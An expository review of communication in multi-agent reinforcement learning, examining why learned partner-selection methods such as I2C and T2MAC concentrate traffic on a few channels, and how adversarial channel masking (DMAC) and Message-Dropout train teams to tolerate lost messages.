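# Adversarial training that spreads communication across channels in multi-agent reinforcement learning

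## How agents in a team learn to communicate, and when a network is fragile

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error, usually for a reward that the whole team shares. A common example is a road junction on a grid, where ten cars follow set routes. Each car's controller observes only the few squares around the car and chooses between gas and brake at every step. Two cars coming round a corner towards the same square can't see each other in time to avoid a crash. Messages can prevent the crash, and reinforcement learning can teach the controllers what to send and, in newer systems, which cars to send it to.

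Agents that choose which teammates to message send fewer messages, but the team may come to depend on a few busy links, so that losing two or three of them severely impairs it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, claim that this happens in practice and propose a method called DMAC to fix it. An adversary learns which links to cut, and the team retrains under those cuts until its messages take more routes. The method makes sense only if traffic does concentrate on a few links and the team needs those links. Even then, it remains to be shown that spreading messages more evenly protects against the disturbances a team will meet, and that this protection justifies the extra messages and training.

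### Agents, rewards and messages

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, models the cooperative problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, and agent $i$ receives only a partial observation $o_i$ of it. All agents act at once, the state changes, and the team receives a shared reward $R(s,a)$, where $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is the joint action. Sharing the reward makes the problem cooperative, but it also makes learning harder. If the agents are ten cars and one causes a crash, the team gets a single number for all ten cars' decisions, which doesn't show which car was responsible.

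A policy is an agent's rule for acting, written $\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$: the probability of action $a_i$ given the history $h_i$ of what the agent has observed and done so far. The history matters because a car that left the field of view two steps ago is still on the road. A value function measures how good a situation is under the team's current policies, as the reward the team can expect from there on:

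$$V^{\pi}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;h_t=h\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the joint history of all the agents, $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the variant $Q^{\pi}(h,a)$, the agents take the joint action $a$ first and follow their policies afterwards, so comparing Q-values shows which actions to prefer.

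Searching for the best set of policies by brute force is infeasible. By Amato's rough count, an agent with $|A|$ actions, $|O|$ possible observations and $H$ steps has $|A|^{|O|^{H}}$ deterministic policies. With two actions, two observations and three steps, that is 256 policies, and ten such agents have $256^{10}$ combinations, about $10^{24}$. Learning methods instead start from one combination and gradually improve it, but they may stop at a local optimum, well short of the best combination. Ma and colleagues attribute concentrated communication to local optima.

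Most current methods ease the problem with centralised training and decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, a simulator can provide any information, including the true state and every agent's observations. Some methods feed this information to a central critic, a network that estimates the value of the joint action and guides updates to each agent's policy. Others learn a Q-function for each agent and combine them into a joint Q-function, and each agent can later act using its own. After training, the agents act without the central components.

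Amato knows of no formal definition of centralized training for decentralized execution (CTDE), and descriptions differ on whether agents can communicate during execution. In his version, each agent acts only on its own history and needs no communication at that stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each agent as using its local observation "and possibly allowed communication". A team that exchanges messages during execution fits only this broader description.

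In early systems, every agent communicated with every other. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes CommNet, one of the first, in which each agent receives the average of all the other agents' internal vectors. This method weights every sender equally and requires instantaneous communication with all agents. With nine agents, that means 72 deliveries per step, many of them of no use to the receiver.

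Later designs decide whether an agent sends a message, or to whom. IC3Net learns a gate that sends an agent's message either to all the others or to none. SchedNet, built for a shared medium with little bandwidth, learns which few agents may broadcast. I2C makes a separate decision for each possible partner, and GA-Comm learns a graph of who may talk to whom for the whole team. Zhu and colleagues call whatever makes this decision a communication policy, whether a designer fixed it in advance or the team learned it. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) keeps the broadcast and explores reducing communication by shrinking the messages with the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool of signal compression.

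### Channels, and what "decentralised" refers to

A channel is the link between a pair of agents, whether or not they use it. Channels are undirected unless stated otherwise, so a team of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ channels, and a team of nine has $9\times 8/2=36$. Concentration is the degree to which a few channels carry most of the communication. Communication is decentralised when it is spread more evenly across channels.

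Spreading communication across channels has little to do with decentralised execution, which means only that each agent picks its own action from what it observes and receives. Execution can be decentralised even when every message passes through one agent. Outside machine learning, *Exploring Decentralized System Architectures and Their Influence on Performance and Robustness*, a dissertation on transit and military systems, found the word "decentralised" applied to decision-making, functions, and a system's internal and external interfaces. Evidence that one kind of decentralisation helps therefore does not show that another kind does.

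### Losing, cutting and falsifying messages

Random loss is the mildest kind of message failure. Each message disappears with a probability unrelated to its importance, as when a radio link fades. This problem differs from scarce bandwidth, and addressing one can worsen the other. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) warns that methods built to send fewer messages may fail on unreliable links, where losing a critical message badly degrades the policy. This is because a team that has pruned every redundant message has no spare copy of the ones that remain.

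In targeted masking, an adversary chooses which messages to remove, and the receiver gets nothing, or zeros, in their place. If one of 36 channels fails at random, a given critical channel is lost one time in 36, whereas an adversary that knows which channel is critical masks it every time.

Message corruption changes a message's content but still delivers it. A car that receives nothing can at least fall back on caution, whereas a car that receives a false "road clear" may drive on. It isn't obvious that spreading communication more evenly helps against corruption, because extra channels bring more uncorrupted messages to set against the false one but also give an attacker more places to insert it. Which effect is larger depends on how the receivers combine the messages.

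Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that much of the intuition in favour of decentralising teams of uncrewed aircraft assumes disruptions are random and only weakly correlated, so that errors average out and redundancy covers the rest. A strategic opponent can instead time small disturbances for the moments when agents hand over tasks or replan, so that the agents' pictures of the world drift apart without any component failing. Their position paper offers no experiments, but they are right to distinguish the two cases, since a team's tolerance of random loss is weak evidence that it can tolerate an adversary.

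### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training puts the disturbance into the training itself. In its textbook form it is a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi\in\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\phi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for whatever the target team can adjust, such as its communication policy, and $\phi$ stands for the adversary's choices. For each $\theta$, the adversary finds the disturbance that minimizes the team's reward, and the team then picks the $\theta$ with the highest worst-case reward. The set $\Phi$ limits the adversary, for example to cutting two channels per step. Without a limit, the adversary would cut every channel and the team would learn to manage without messages. Ma and colleagues instead penalize the adversary for each cut, which can have the same effect as a hard limit.

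An example with invented numbers shows what the formula rewards. Suppose a concentrated team earns 10 when undisturbed, 2 if it loses its one critical channel, and 10 if it loses any other. A more evenly connected team earns 9 when undisturbed and 7 after losing any single channel. If an adversary can cut one channel, the even team does better, earning 7 while the concentrated team earns 2. If the lost channel is instead a random one of 36, the concentrated team does better, averaging $(35\times 10+2)/36\approx 9.8$ while the even team earns 7. Ordinary training has no adversary, so it gives the team no reason to abandon the concentrated pattern.

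In practice, a second learning system plays the adversary and only approximates the inner minimum. Like any learning system, it can get stuck on a suboptimal solution. If it misses the most damaging cut, the team trains against a weaker attack than the formula specifies, and a test with the same adversary will overstate the team's robustness.

### Hubs, accidents and attacks

The idea that concentration makes a network fragile has a well-known source in physics. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two kinds of artificial network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One was homogeneous, with roughly the same number of links at every node, and the other was scale-free, with few links at most nodes and many at a small number of hubs. They removed nodes either at random or in order from most to least connected, and tracked the average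 shortest path length between the remaining nodes.

Removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random did not change its average path length, because most nodes have few connections and random failures nearly always hit those. Removing the 5% with the most connections doubled the average path length, and removing around 18% this way broke the network into isolated fragments. The homogeneous network showed no comparable difference between random and targeted removal. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5% at random left path lengths unchanged, while removing the 2.5% with the most connections more than tripled them. Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, reports the same tolerance of random failure and vulnerability to targeted removal in biological networks, including the metabolic networks of several organisms.

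Six nodes are enough to show the mechanism. In a star, one hub connects to five outer nodes. In a ring, each node connects to two neighbours.

| | Star | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Links in use, out of 15 possible | 5 | 6 |
| Average shortest path, intact | 1.67 | 1.80 |
| After losing an outer node (in the ring, any node) | the other five stay in contact; average path 1.60 | the other five stay in contact; average path 2.00 |
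| After losing the hub | no two nodes in contact | the ring has no hub |
| After losing one link | one node cut off | all six stay in contact; average path 2.33 |

The star uses fewer links than the ring and passes messages faster. If one of the six nodes fails at random, the star is left in better shape than the ring five times out of six, but losing the central node disconnects all the others. The star's five links are equally important, so the spread looks perfectly even if one compares only the links in use. To detect the weakness at the central node, one has to include the ten idle links in the comparison or add up the traffic at each node.

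In MARL, an adversary that masks channels attacks links, whereas Albert and colleagues removed nodes. Holme, Kim and colleagues (2002) studied both kinds of attack in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*. They ranked links by betweenness, which is how many of the shortest paths between nodes use a link, among other measures. They also found that an attacker who recalculates the ranking after every removal often does more harm than one who keeps the original ranking, because each removal changes the network's structure. This is a reason to expect an adversary that chooses channels afresh at each time step to do more harm than one that masks a fixed list of important channels.

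### What the command-and-control study found

Ma and colleagues draw their motivation from "decentralization theory in sociology", according to which an overly centralised network risks collapse if a few key nodes fail. *Robustness of decentralized decision-making architectures in command and control systems* (Boss and Gralla, 2022), published in the journal *Systems Engineering*, is the only work they cite for this theory. Boss and Gralla simulated a military organisation but did not test the failure of key nodes.

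Boss and Gralla modelled a three-level hierarchy, loosely based on the US Air Force's system for directing combat aircraft, and placed the authority to assign aircraft to targets at the top, middle or bottom level. They tested 27 sets of conditions, combining three settings each for the number of targets and aircraft, the message delay, and the speed and range of the aircraft. They measured performance as the percentage of targets neutralised, and robustness as the share of the 27 conditions in which the system reached a required level of performance, so robustness depends on the level chosen.

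The centralised version did very well in good conditions, but its performance fell quickly as conditions worsened. When the requirement was 90% of targets, it succeeded in about 55% of the conditions. The decentralised version scored lower but more steadily, and was the most robust only when the requirement was modest. Its local commanders spent much of their time waiting for aircraft, or had aircraft waiting for targets. Hybrids that allocated aircraft centrally and left the choice of targets to lower levels generally did better than both, though they did less well where messages travelled slowly. The paper concludes that "there is no best degree of decentralization".

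The cited source, by Boss and Gralla, is engineering rather than social science, and it concerns who holds authority rather than which links carry traffic. It is also much more cautious about how far to decentralise than the sentence that cites it. Boss and Gralla argue that the literature has used the word "decentralization" imprecisely. The work of Albert and colleagues does support the claim about key nodes, so the wrong citation does not undermine the idea behind DMAC. But the citation does not show that social science had already found an even spread to be better.

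### From fixed networks to teams that learn

The network results apply only partly to MARL teams. Albert and colleagues removed nodes from graphs that otherwise stayed the same. Holme and colleagues noted that this is a limited model of social networks, because an organisation under attack would probably rearrange itself for protection. A trained MARL team falls between these cases. Its learned parameters usually stay fixed at run time, but a learned communication policy chooses partners again at every step, so cutting a channel can change the traffic in later steps. During training, the team can relearn everything, which adversarial training depends on.

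A team can lose connectivity without losing much reward. An isolated node in a graph has lost its function, but an isolated car still has its own view of the road and may get through safely. A channel is critical if removing it greatly lowers the team's reward, which has to be measured by cutting the channel. Counting messages is not enough, because the busiest channel may carry information its receiver already has, while a channel that is silent for most of the episode may carry the one warning that prevents a collision. Teams are also much smaller than the networks in which scale-free patterns are found. Those patterns are statistical regularities across thousands of nodes, and a team of nine is too small to have a meaningful distribution of hubs.

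Experiments in this area reuse a few simulated tasks, and Ma and colleagues use four of them. They measure performance on each task by win rate, the share of episodes in which the team completes the task.

- StarCraft micromanagement, from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), consists of small battles in the game StarCraft II in which every unit has its own agent and a partial view. Ma and colleagues use a map called 1c3s5z, with nine agents of three types, and the team wins by defeating its opponent.
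- Traffic Junction is the road crossing of the opening example, where cars on pre-assigned routes must get through without colliding and pay a penalty for time. Ma and colleagues run it with ten cars, hence 45 channels.
- Predator Prey sets a group of agents to capture prey that moves unpredictably on a flat surface. The DMAC experiments have eight agents and 28 channels.
- Cooperative Navigation, from the same family of simple two-dimensional worlds, asks agents to reach different landmarks without running into each other. With seven agents and 21 channels it is the smallest team of the four.

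## I2C and T2MAC: how choosing partners leads to a few busy channels

Ma and colleagues measured how concentrated communication was in two existing systems, I2C and T2MAC, before retraining them. Agents in both systems choose partners instead of broadcasting, and learn to choose in much the same way. During training, each system calculates how much one agent matters to another's decision, compares the result with a threshold, and trains a small network to predict the resulting yes or no from what an agent observes. The two systems use different calculations, but neither accounts for a message's value as a backup.

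### I2C: asking the agents that would change one's decision

In I2C, introduced in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020), agents request observations from selected teammates. For each teammate $j$ in agent $i$'s field of view, a "prior network" takes $i$'s observation $o_i$ and $j$'s identity $d_j$, and outputs a belief $b_i(o_i,d_j)$ that contacting $j$ is worthwhile. If the belief is high enough, $i$ sends a request and $j$ replies with its own observation, or an encoding of it. Agent $i$ then acts on its own observation and the replies.

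To train this network, Ding and colleagues need examples of worthwhile requests, and they get them from the central critic's values $Q(a,o)$, where $o$ stands for all the agents' observations. They first turn the critic's values into probabilities for $i$'s action when the actions of all the others, $a_{-i}$, are known:

$$P(a_i\mid a_{-i},o)=\frac{\exp(\lambda Q(a_i,a_{-i},o))}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp(\lambda Q(a_i',a_{-i},o))}$$

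The positive constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the probabilities favour high-valued actions. Next they treat $j$'s action as unknown and sum over everything $j$ could do, keeping the actions of the remaining agents, $a_{-ij}$, fixed:

$$P(a_i\mid a_{-ij},o)=\sum_{a_j}\frac{\exp(\lambda Q(a_i,a_j,a_{-ij},o))}{\sum_{a_i',a_j'}\exp(\lambda Q(a_i',a_j',a_{-ij},o))}$$

The causal effect of $j$ on $i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart:

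$$\mathcal{I}_i^j=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(a_i\mid a_{-i},o)\,\|\,P(a_i\mid a_{-ij},o)\big)$$

Suppose cars $i$ and $j$ approach the same square, with $\lambda=1$. In this invented example, the value is −3 if both cars go, 1 if $i$ goes and $j$ brakes, and 0 if $i$ brakes. When $j$'s action is unknown, $i$ goes with probability 0.58. If $j$ is going, that probability falls to 0.05 and the causal effect is 0.66. If $j$ is braking, the probability rises only to 0.73 and the effect is 0.05. A car on a distant road, whose action changes none of these values, has an effect of zero.

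A threshold $\delta$ converts the effect into a label: $y_i^j=1$ if $\mathcal{I}_i^j\ge\delta$, and 0 otherwise. The prior network learns to predict the label by minimising the binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[-y_i^j\log b_i(o_i,d_j)-(1-y_i^j)\log(1-b_i(o_i,d_j))\big]$$

The published formula has a plus sign before the first term. This is evidently a mistake, because minimising the formula would train the network to output no for the examples labelled yes. Ding and colleagues choose $\delta$ by sorting the causal effects in the training data, trying values such as the 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles, and keeping whichever works best. The label is therefore yes for roughly 10% to 30% of the examples.

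The causal effect measures how much a teammate adds given what the others do, so two teammates whose warnings could replace each other both score low. Suppose a third car $k$ is also about to enter the square. Car $i$ should now brake whatever $j$ does, so $j$'s causal effect is close to zero, and by the same reasoning so is $k$'s. The prior network takes only $i$'s observation as input and learns an average over many situations, so it won't necessarily ignore both cars in practice, but a teammate's ability to serve as a backup still doesn't raise its score.

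I2C's partner selection works well on the task it was built for. In Cooperative Navigation with seven agents, I2C reached a reward of −0.73, compared with −1.08 when agents contacted every teammate they could see and −1.26 without communication. Ding and colleagues also tested agents that chose partners at random, with the number of requests tuned to match I2C's. These agents got −1.30, slightly worse than with no communication. The choice of partner therefore made a large difference even when the volume of messages was the same.

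### T2MAC: scoring a link by the evidence it adds

In T2MAC the sender chooses. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *T2MAC*, have each agent convert its observation into evidence, a non-negative number $e^k$ for each of its $K$ possible actions. The agent makes one set of evidence for its own decision and a separate set for each teammate, and these separate sets are the messages. Evidence determines a belief $b^k$ in each action and an overall uncertainty $u$:

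$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e^k+1),\qquad b^k=\frac{e^k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad u+\sum_{k=1}^{K}b^k=1$$

An agent with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1, and more evidence brings it down. When $j$ receives a message from $i$, it combines the two sets of beliefs by Dempster's rule, an established formula for pooling evidence from separate sources:

$$\hat b_j^k=\frac{b_i^k b_j^k+b_i^k u_j+b_j^k u_i}{1-C},\qquad \hat u_j=\frac{u_i u_j}{1-C},\qquad C=\sum_{k\ne k'}b_i^k b_j^{k'}$$

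$C$ measures how far the two sources disagree. (The paper has $u_j$ in place of $u_i$ in the last term of the numerator, but the beliefs then no longer add up correctly.) The value of the link from $i$ to $j$ is the drop in the receiver's uncertainty:

$$v_{ij}=u_j-\hat u_j$$

Suppose a car has two actions, gas and brake, and one unit of evidence for each, so its uncertainty is $2/4=0.5$. A teammate sends a message with six units of evidence for braking and none for gas, which has an uncertainty of 0.25. Combining the two raises the car's belief in braking to 0.77 and lowers its uncertainty to 0.15, so the link is worth 0.35.

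Sun and colleagues label a link "retain" ($y_{ij}=1$) if its value is above a constant threshold and "cut" ($y_{ij}=0$) if it is below. They then train a selector network on these labels with the same cross-entropy loss as I2C, although their printed formula omits the minus sign. During execution, agents use the selector to choose whom to message.

Under these formulas, a link's value can never be negative. The beliefs and uncertainty of each source add up to 1, so $1-C$ is at least $u_i$, and $\hat u_j$ can't exceed $u_j$. Even a message that contradicts the receiver's belief raises the score. If the receiver has a belief of 0.75 in gas, the message has a belief of 0.75 in braking, and each has an uncertainty of 0.25, the combination gives 0.43 to each action and an uncertainty of 0.14. The receiver no longer favors either action, yet its measured uncertainty has fallen. T2MAC therefore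 scores how much evidence a link adds, whether or not that evidence is correct, and cuts links only because of the threshold.

In StarCraft, T2MAC communicated at 56% of the rate of systems in which every agent always broadcasts. Sun and colleagues attribute a 37.2% performance improvement to communication and divide it by the 56% to get an efficiency of 66.4%. A spare channel that the team rarely needs can only lower this score, because it adds communication without improving performance in undisturbed tests.

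### How uneven the channels were

Ma and colleagues measured how often T2MAC and I2C used each of the 36 channels in the StarCraft task. T2MAC's communication frequency ranged from 8.2 to 47.3 across channels, with a mean of 28.6 and a standard deviation of 14.0, and I2C's ranged from 8.0 to 51.2. In both systems, the busiest channel was used about six times as often as the least-used one. The main text gives no unit for these frequencies, so only their ratios are meaningful. In Predator Prey, T2MAC's busiest channel had about 1.85 times the mean frequency, compared with 1.65 times in StarCraft.

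Ma and colleagues also claim that 30% of the channels carry nearly 70% of T2MAC's communication. If the claim and the frequencies count the same thing, this is impossible. No channel in StarCraft exceeds 47.3, so even if the busiest 30% all reached that maximum, their share would be

$$0.3\times\frac{47.3}{28.6}\approx 50\%$$

Those channels would need an average frequency of about 67 to carry 70%. The same calculation for Predator Prey gives a maximum of about 56%.

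The standard deviation also means that the busiest 30% of channels must carry at least about 40% of T2MAC's traffic in StarCraft. A share that low fits all four StarCraft figures if roughly a third of the channels have the minimum frequency of 8.2 and the rest all have a frequency of about 38. The busiest 30% therefore carry between 40% and 50% of the traffic, compared with 30% under an even spread. Channel use is clearly uneven, but less so than the claim suggests. The published summary can't rule out the 40% case, which would be better described as a few quiet channels than a few busy ones.

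The 70% claim may refer to the busiest channels at each step, while the frequencies may be averages over a longer period. If four agents take turns to broadcast, one agent sends all the messages at any given step, but after four steps all have sent equally often. This team would be vulnerable to an adversary that chooses which channels to cut at every step, and much less vulnerable to one that always cuts the same few. Average frequencies per channel capture only concentration that lasts, so concentration at each step needs a different measurement.

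### Local optima and thresholds

Ma and colleagues don't test their explanation that the team is stuck in a local optimum, but it is plausible. A team that relies on a few channels may get less reward if it moves a little of its traffic to an unfamiliar one, so small updates keep it where it is, even if a very different pattern would get more. But the explanation holds only if a better pattern exists for the undisturbed task, and the frequencies can't show whether one does. The concentrated pattern might be the best one when nothing goes wrong. Evidence for a local optimum would be a team that spread its messages after retraining and then, without any disturbance, won more often than a comparison team with the same amount of extra training.

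The selection thresholds offer a more direct explanation. Suppose T2MAC's threshold is 0.20 and two links are consistently worth 0.21 and 0.19. Training always labels the first "retain" and the second "cut", so a slight difference in value can lead to a large difference in how often the links are used.

A threshold does not necessarily concentrate traffic on a few channels, however. I2C's percentile rule determines how many training examples have a yes label, but not which pairs of agents they belong to. If every pair had a yes label in 20% of its examples, the team would send few messages and still use all its channels equally. Thresholds explain the drop in messages and can amplify differences between channels, but those differences must have another cause. Training the same system with several thresholds would show how much the threshold amplifies them.

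Bandwidth penalties are a less likely cause here, because neither I2C nor T2MAC, as published, includes a per-message penalty in its training objective. Other systems do restrict or penalise communication. In *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025) add terms to the objective that favour compact messages and messages that differ between agents, since they regard similar messages as wasteful. These terms act on content and needn't change how often a team uses each channel, but they could leave the team without spare copies of its messages even when traffic is spread evenly.

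### Feedback between use and skill

Concentration may also build on itself. An agent that often receives messages over a channel gets more practice at reading them. This makes the channel more useful, so the agent has more reason to use it.

In an invented example, an agent can learn from two channels, A and B, that carry equally good information. By chance, it starts by using A 55% of the time and B 45%. Its skill at reading each channel is proportional to its recent use of that channel, and its use in the next round is proportional to its current use multiplied by its skill. The ratio of A's use to B's is therefore squared every round.

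| Round | Use of A | Use of B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% |

After four rounds, A looks indispensable, and cutting it would leave the agent with only B, which it can barely read. If the agent had started at 45/55, it would have ended up relying on B instead. This result depends on how strong the feedback is. If use in the next round depended on skill alone, the split would stay at 55/45.

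The best-documented case of such feedback comes from mixture-of-experts networks, in which a gate sends each input to a few of many sub-networks called "experts". *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the gate tends to settle on the same few experts, because the favoured experts train faster and the gate then selects them even more. *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (2022) adds that this process leaves training in a poor local optimum. If the same thing happens in agent teams, feedback and local optima are parts of one explanation, because the feedback leads the team into the local optimum.

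More recently, *Rethinking Gating Mechanism in Sparse MoE* (2025) found the same collapse. A standard gate with no balancing term picked only a few experts throughout training. The balancing term, which is meant to even out use, worked against the gate's own learning and didn't help it identify the best expert. On two of the datasets, a different gate with no balancing term did best.

Agents that choose partners can also develop lasting preferences when all partners are equally good. In *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, individuals first pick partners at random, then become more likely to return to those whose company was rewarding. Structure emerges even when every partner gives exactly the same reward. The model contains no neural networks or messages, but it shows that an uneven pattern of partner choice doesn't prove that the task favors some partners.

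There is less evidence from communicating teams. In *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2019) describe the necessary coupling in SchedNet, which learns which agents may broadcast. When the scheduler changes, each agent receives a different mix of messages and adjusts how it reads them. The senders then adjust their encoding, which changes the scheduler again. They don't measure whether this loop makes communication more concentrated.

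T2MAC's design could also produce this effect. Each agent has a separate output layer for each teammate, and a layer whose messages the teammate doesn't use learns little from the team's reward. However, T2MAC computes a value for every link during training, so a neglected link can regain its "retain" label.

I2C is harder to explain this way. In their experiments, Ding and colleagues first trained the prior network on data from an existing system, then froze it while the agents learned to act on messages. They found that training in these two stages was faster. Practice at reading a channel can't change a frozen rule for choosing partners, although it may change how the agents behave and so which situations they meet. Yet in StarCraft, I2C's channels had a slightly wider range than T2MAC's. If Ma and colleagues trained I2C in the same two stages, this feedback is unlikely to be the main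 cause of its uneven channel use.

### Differences in role and distance

Some agents have more useful information to share than others. Kim and colleagues tested this with four predators hunting one prey, where only one predator could broadcast at each step. One predator saw 5×5 squares and the other three saw 3×3. In a sample of 25 steps, SchedNet gave the predator with the larger view 14 turns and the others 3, 4 and 4. This learned schedule improved performance by 43% over giving everyone equal turns, so uneven communication worked better in this case, at least while all the messages arrived.

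SchedNet's figures are for senders, but they also imply uneven channel use. Each broadcast reaches three teammates, so the 25 steps produce 75 deliveries. The three channels that connect to the far-sighted predator carry 53 of them, so half of the team's six channels carry 71% of its traffic. All the excess comes from one agent seeing farther than the others, not from a bad optimum.

Channel use also depends on distance and timing. In the I2C experiments on Cooperative Navigation and Predator Prey, agents could contact only their three nearest teammates. In Cooperative Navigation, they contacted more than 80% of the teammates they could see early in the episode, while deciding who would take which landmark, and only about 10% by the end. In the traffic junction experiment, cars communicated heavily as they approached and crossed the junction, and much less afterwards. Ding and colleagues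 had restricted each car's view to its own square because seeing even one square further made messages almost unnecessary. Small changes to what agents can see may therefore determine which channels matter and whether communication is needed at all.

These patterns don't necessarily make some channels busier in a long-run average. The pairs of cars that meet at the junction change from one episode to the next, so traffic can concentrate in one place and still spread evenly over the pairs. The same holds for identical predators that start at random positions, as in Ding and colleagues' experiments, because any two are near each other about as often as any other two. If the predators in the DMAC experiments are also interchangeable, and the averages cover many episodes, distance can't explain a channel with 1.85 times the mean frequency. The team would have to have learned a preference for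 particular teammates. In StarCraft, by contrast, the map has one colossus, three stalkers and five zealots, which differ in range and use, so some pairs may always have more information to exchange.

A designer can also concentrate communication on a few channels deliberately. *Learning Structured Communication for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) divides agents into groups, each of which elects a leader. Ordinary agents exchange messages with their leader, and the leaders exchange messages with each other. Sheng and colleagues use this arrangement to keep communication manageable in large teams, and they acknowledge that routing everything through a single central agent creates a bottleneck. The leaders change as the agents move, so the busiest channels can change too.

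### Comparing the busy channels across training runs

One way to separate these causes is to train the same system several times with different random seeds, which set the initial network weights and the random choices during learning, and compare which channels become busy. If the task makes certain channels valuable, they should be busy in nearly every run. If the pattern came from chance events early in training, as in the example with channels A and B, the busy channels should vary from run to run.

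For StarCraft, the comparison could use the 11 busiest of the 36 channels in each run. If the busiest channels were random, two runs would share 3 or 4 of them on average, so an overlap of 9 or 10 would strongly suggest that the task is the cause. However, the five zealots are interchangeable, as are the three stalkers, so it would be better to compare pairs by unit type. If the colossus's eight channels are the busiest in every run, it matters little that its most frequent partner is a different zealot each time. In Predator Prey, the agents are identical and their numbering is arbitrary, so the busiest channels will probably differ between runs. It would be more useful to check whether the same channels stay busiest over many episodes of a single run.

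If different runs favour different channels, the pattern is partly arbitrary but not necessarily bad, since those runs can win equally often. If the runs favour the same channels, there is more than one possible explanation. All the runs share a threshold and a network design, and if they also reuse the same frozen prior network, it would bias I2C toward the same channels every time. Nearly every run might also settle into the same poor optimum.

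One could test for that last possibility by forcing some teams to use their channels evenly early in training and then removing the constraint. Designers of mixture-of-experts networks have used a similar early constraint to avoid the local minimum described in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. If those teams kept using their channels evenly and won more often than teams trained normally, local optima would be a convincing explanation. If they drifted back to the same few channels, the uneven pattern would more likely reflect what the task rewards, in which case only a change in training conditions could make channel use more even.

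## Message-Dropout and MA3C: training with lost and altered messages

The simplest way to change the training conditions is to drop messages at random while the team learns. *Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) does this, mainly to cope with large inputs. (This is Woojun Kim, not the Kim of the SchedNet paper.) Each agent receives every teammate's raw observation, so its input grows with the team, and its own observation, usually the most useful part, makes up less and less of it. In one eight-agent task, agents that received every message did worse than agents that received none. Dropping messages in effect shrinks the input and speeds up learning, and it also helps the team tolerate broken links.

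### Dropping whole messages

Each agent $i$ learns a value function $Q_i(o_i,m_i,a_i)$, where $m_i$ stands for the messages it has received. It stores its experience in a memory and learns from random samples of it. In each sample, Message-Dropout replaces each teammate's message with zeros with probability $p$, independently of the other messages. In a team of three, agent 1 therefore learns from four versions of its input:

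$$(o_1,m_{12},m_{13}),\quad (o_1,m_{12},0),\quad (o_1,0,m_{13}),\quad (o_1,0,0)$$

In a team of $N$ agents, dropping messages produces $2^{N-1}$ possible versions of an agent's network, from one that receives every message to one that receives none. When an agent acts, during or after training, it uses every message that arrives and multiplies the weights leading out of the message inputs by $1-p$. Without this correction, messages would affect its decisions more than they did on average during learning. Kim and colleagues interpret the result as a rough average over the $2^{N-1}$ networks.

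Message-Dropout never drops the agent's own observation, because an agent doesn't lose its own sensors when a radio link fails. When Kim and colleagues dropped that observation as well, training was slower than with no dropout at all. They also tried dropping individual numbers instead of whole messages. This worked less well, and training failed when they also dropped numbers from the agent's own observation.

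Message-Dropout mainly tests pursuit, a task in which six or eight agents hunt two evaders on a grid and capture one by blocking it on all four sides. It compares dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1 by the number of captures in 500 steps, averaged over 1,000 episodes and seven random seeds. The best rates were around 0.2 to 0.3, though rates from 0.2 to 0.5 gave similar results. In Cooperative Navigation with eight or ten agents, rates of 0.2 and 0.5 both beat full communication and no communication. A third task, Waterworld, has little to do with lost messages, because its dropout applies to the central critic, which the agents no longer use after training.

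Kim and colleagues tested broken links by training pursuit teams as before and then cutting either a random half of the connections or all of them. With half the connections cut, the Message-Dropout team caught more evaders than either a team trained with full communication or a team trained without any. With all the connections cut, it still beat the full-communication team, but the team trained without communication did best. They plot these scores but do not give the numbers, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was.

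The method drops messages only when the network learns from stored experience, and the agents receive every message while gathering that experience. The learning target leaves out the same messages when it values the next step, but it uses all of them to choose the next action. The agents therefore never practise choosing actions with messages missing, and they may never encounter the situations that ten steps without messages would lead to. A test with long interruptions could expose this limitation.

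### How rarely two given channels fail together

Take one receiver in a team of eight, which hears from seven teammates, and suppose that two of the seven channels are critical to it. The draws are independent, so the probabilities follow directly from $p$:

| Dropout rate $p$ | One given channel missing | Both given channels missing | Both missing and the other five working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 4% | 1.3% |
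| 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |

An adversary that can cut two channels would always choose the case in the last column. That case makes up at most about 1.5% of samples at any dropout rate, because raising the rate also drops more of the other messages.

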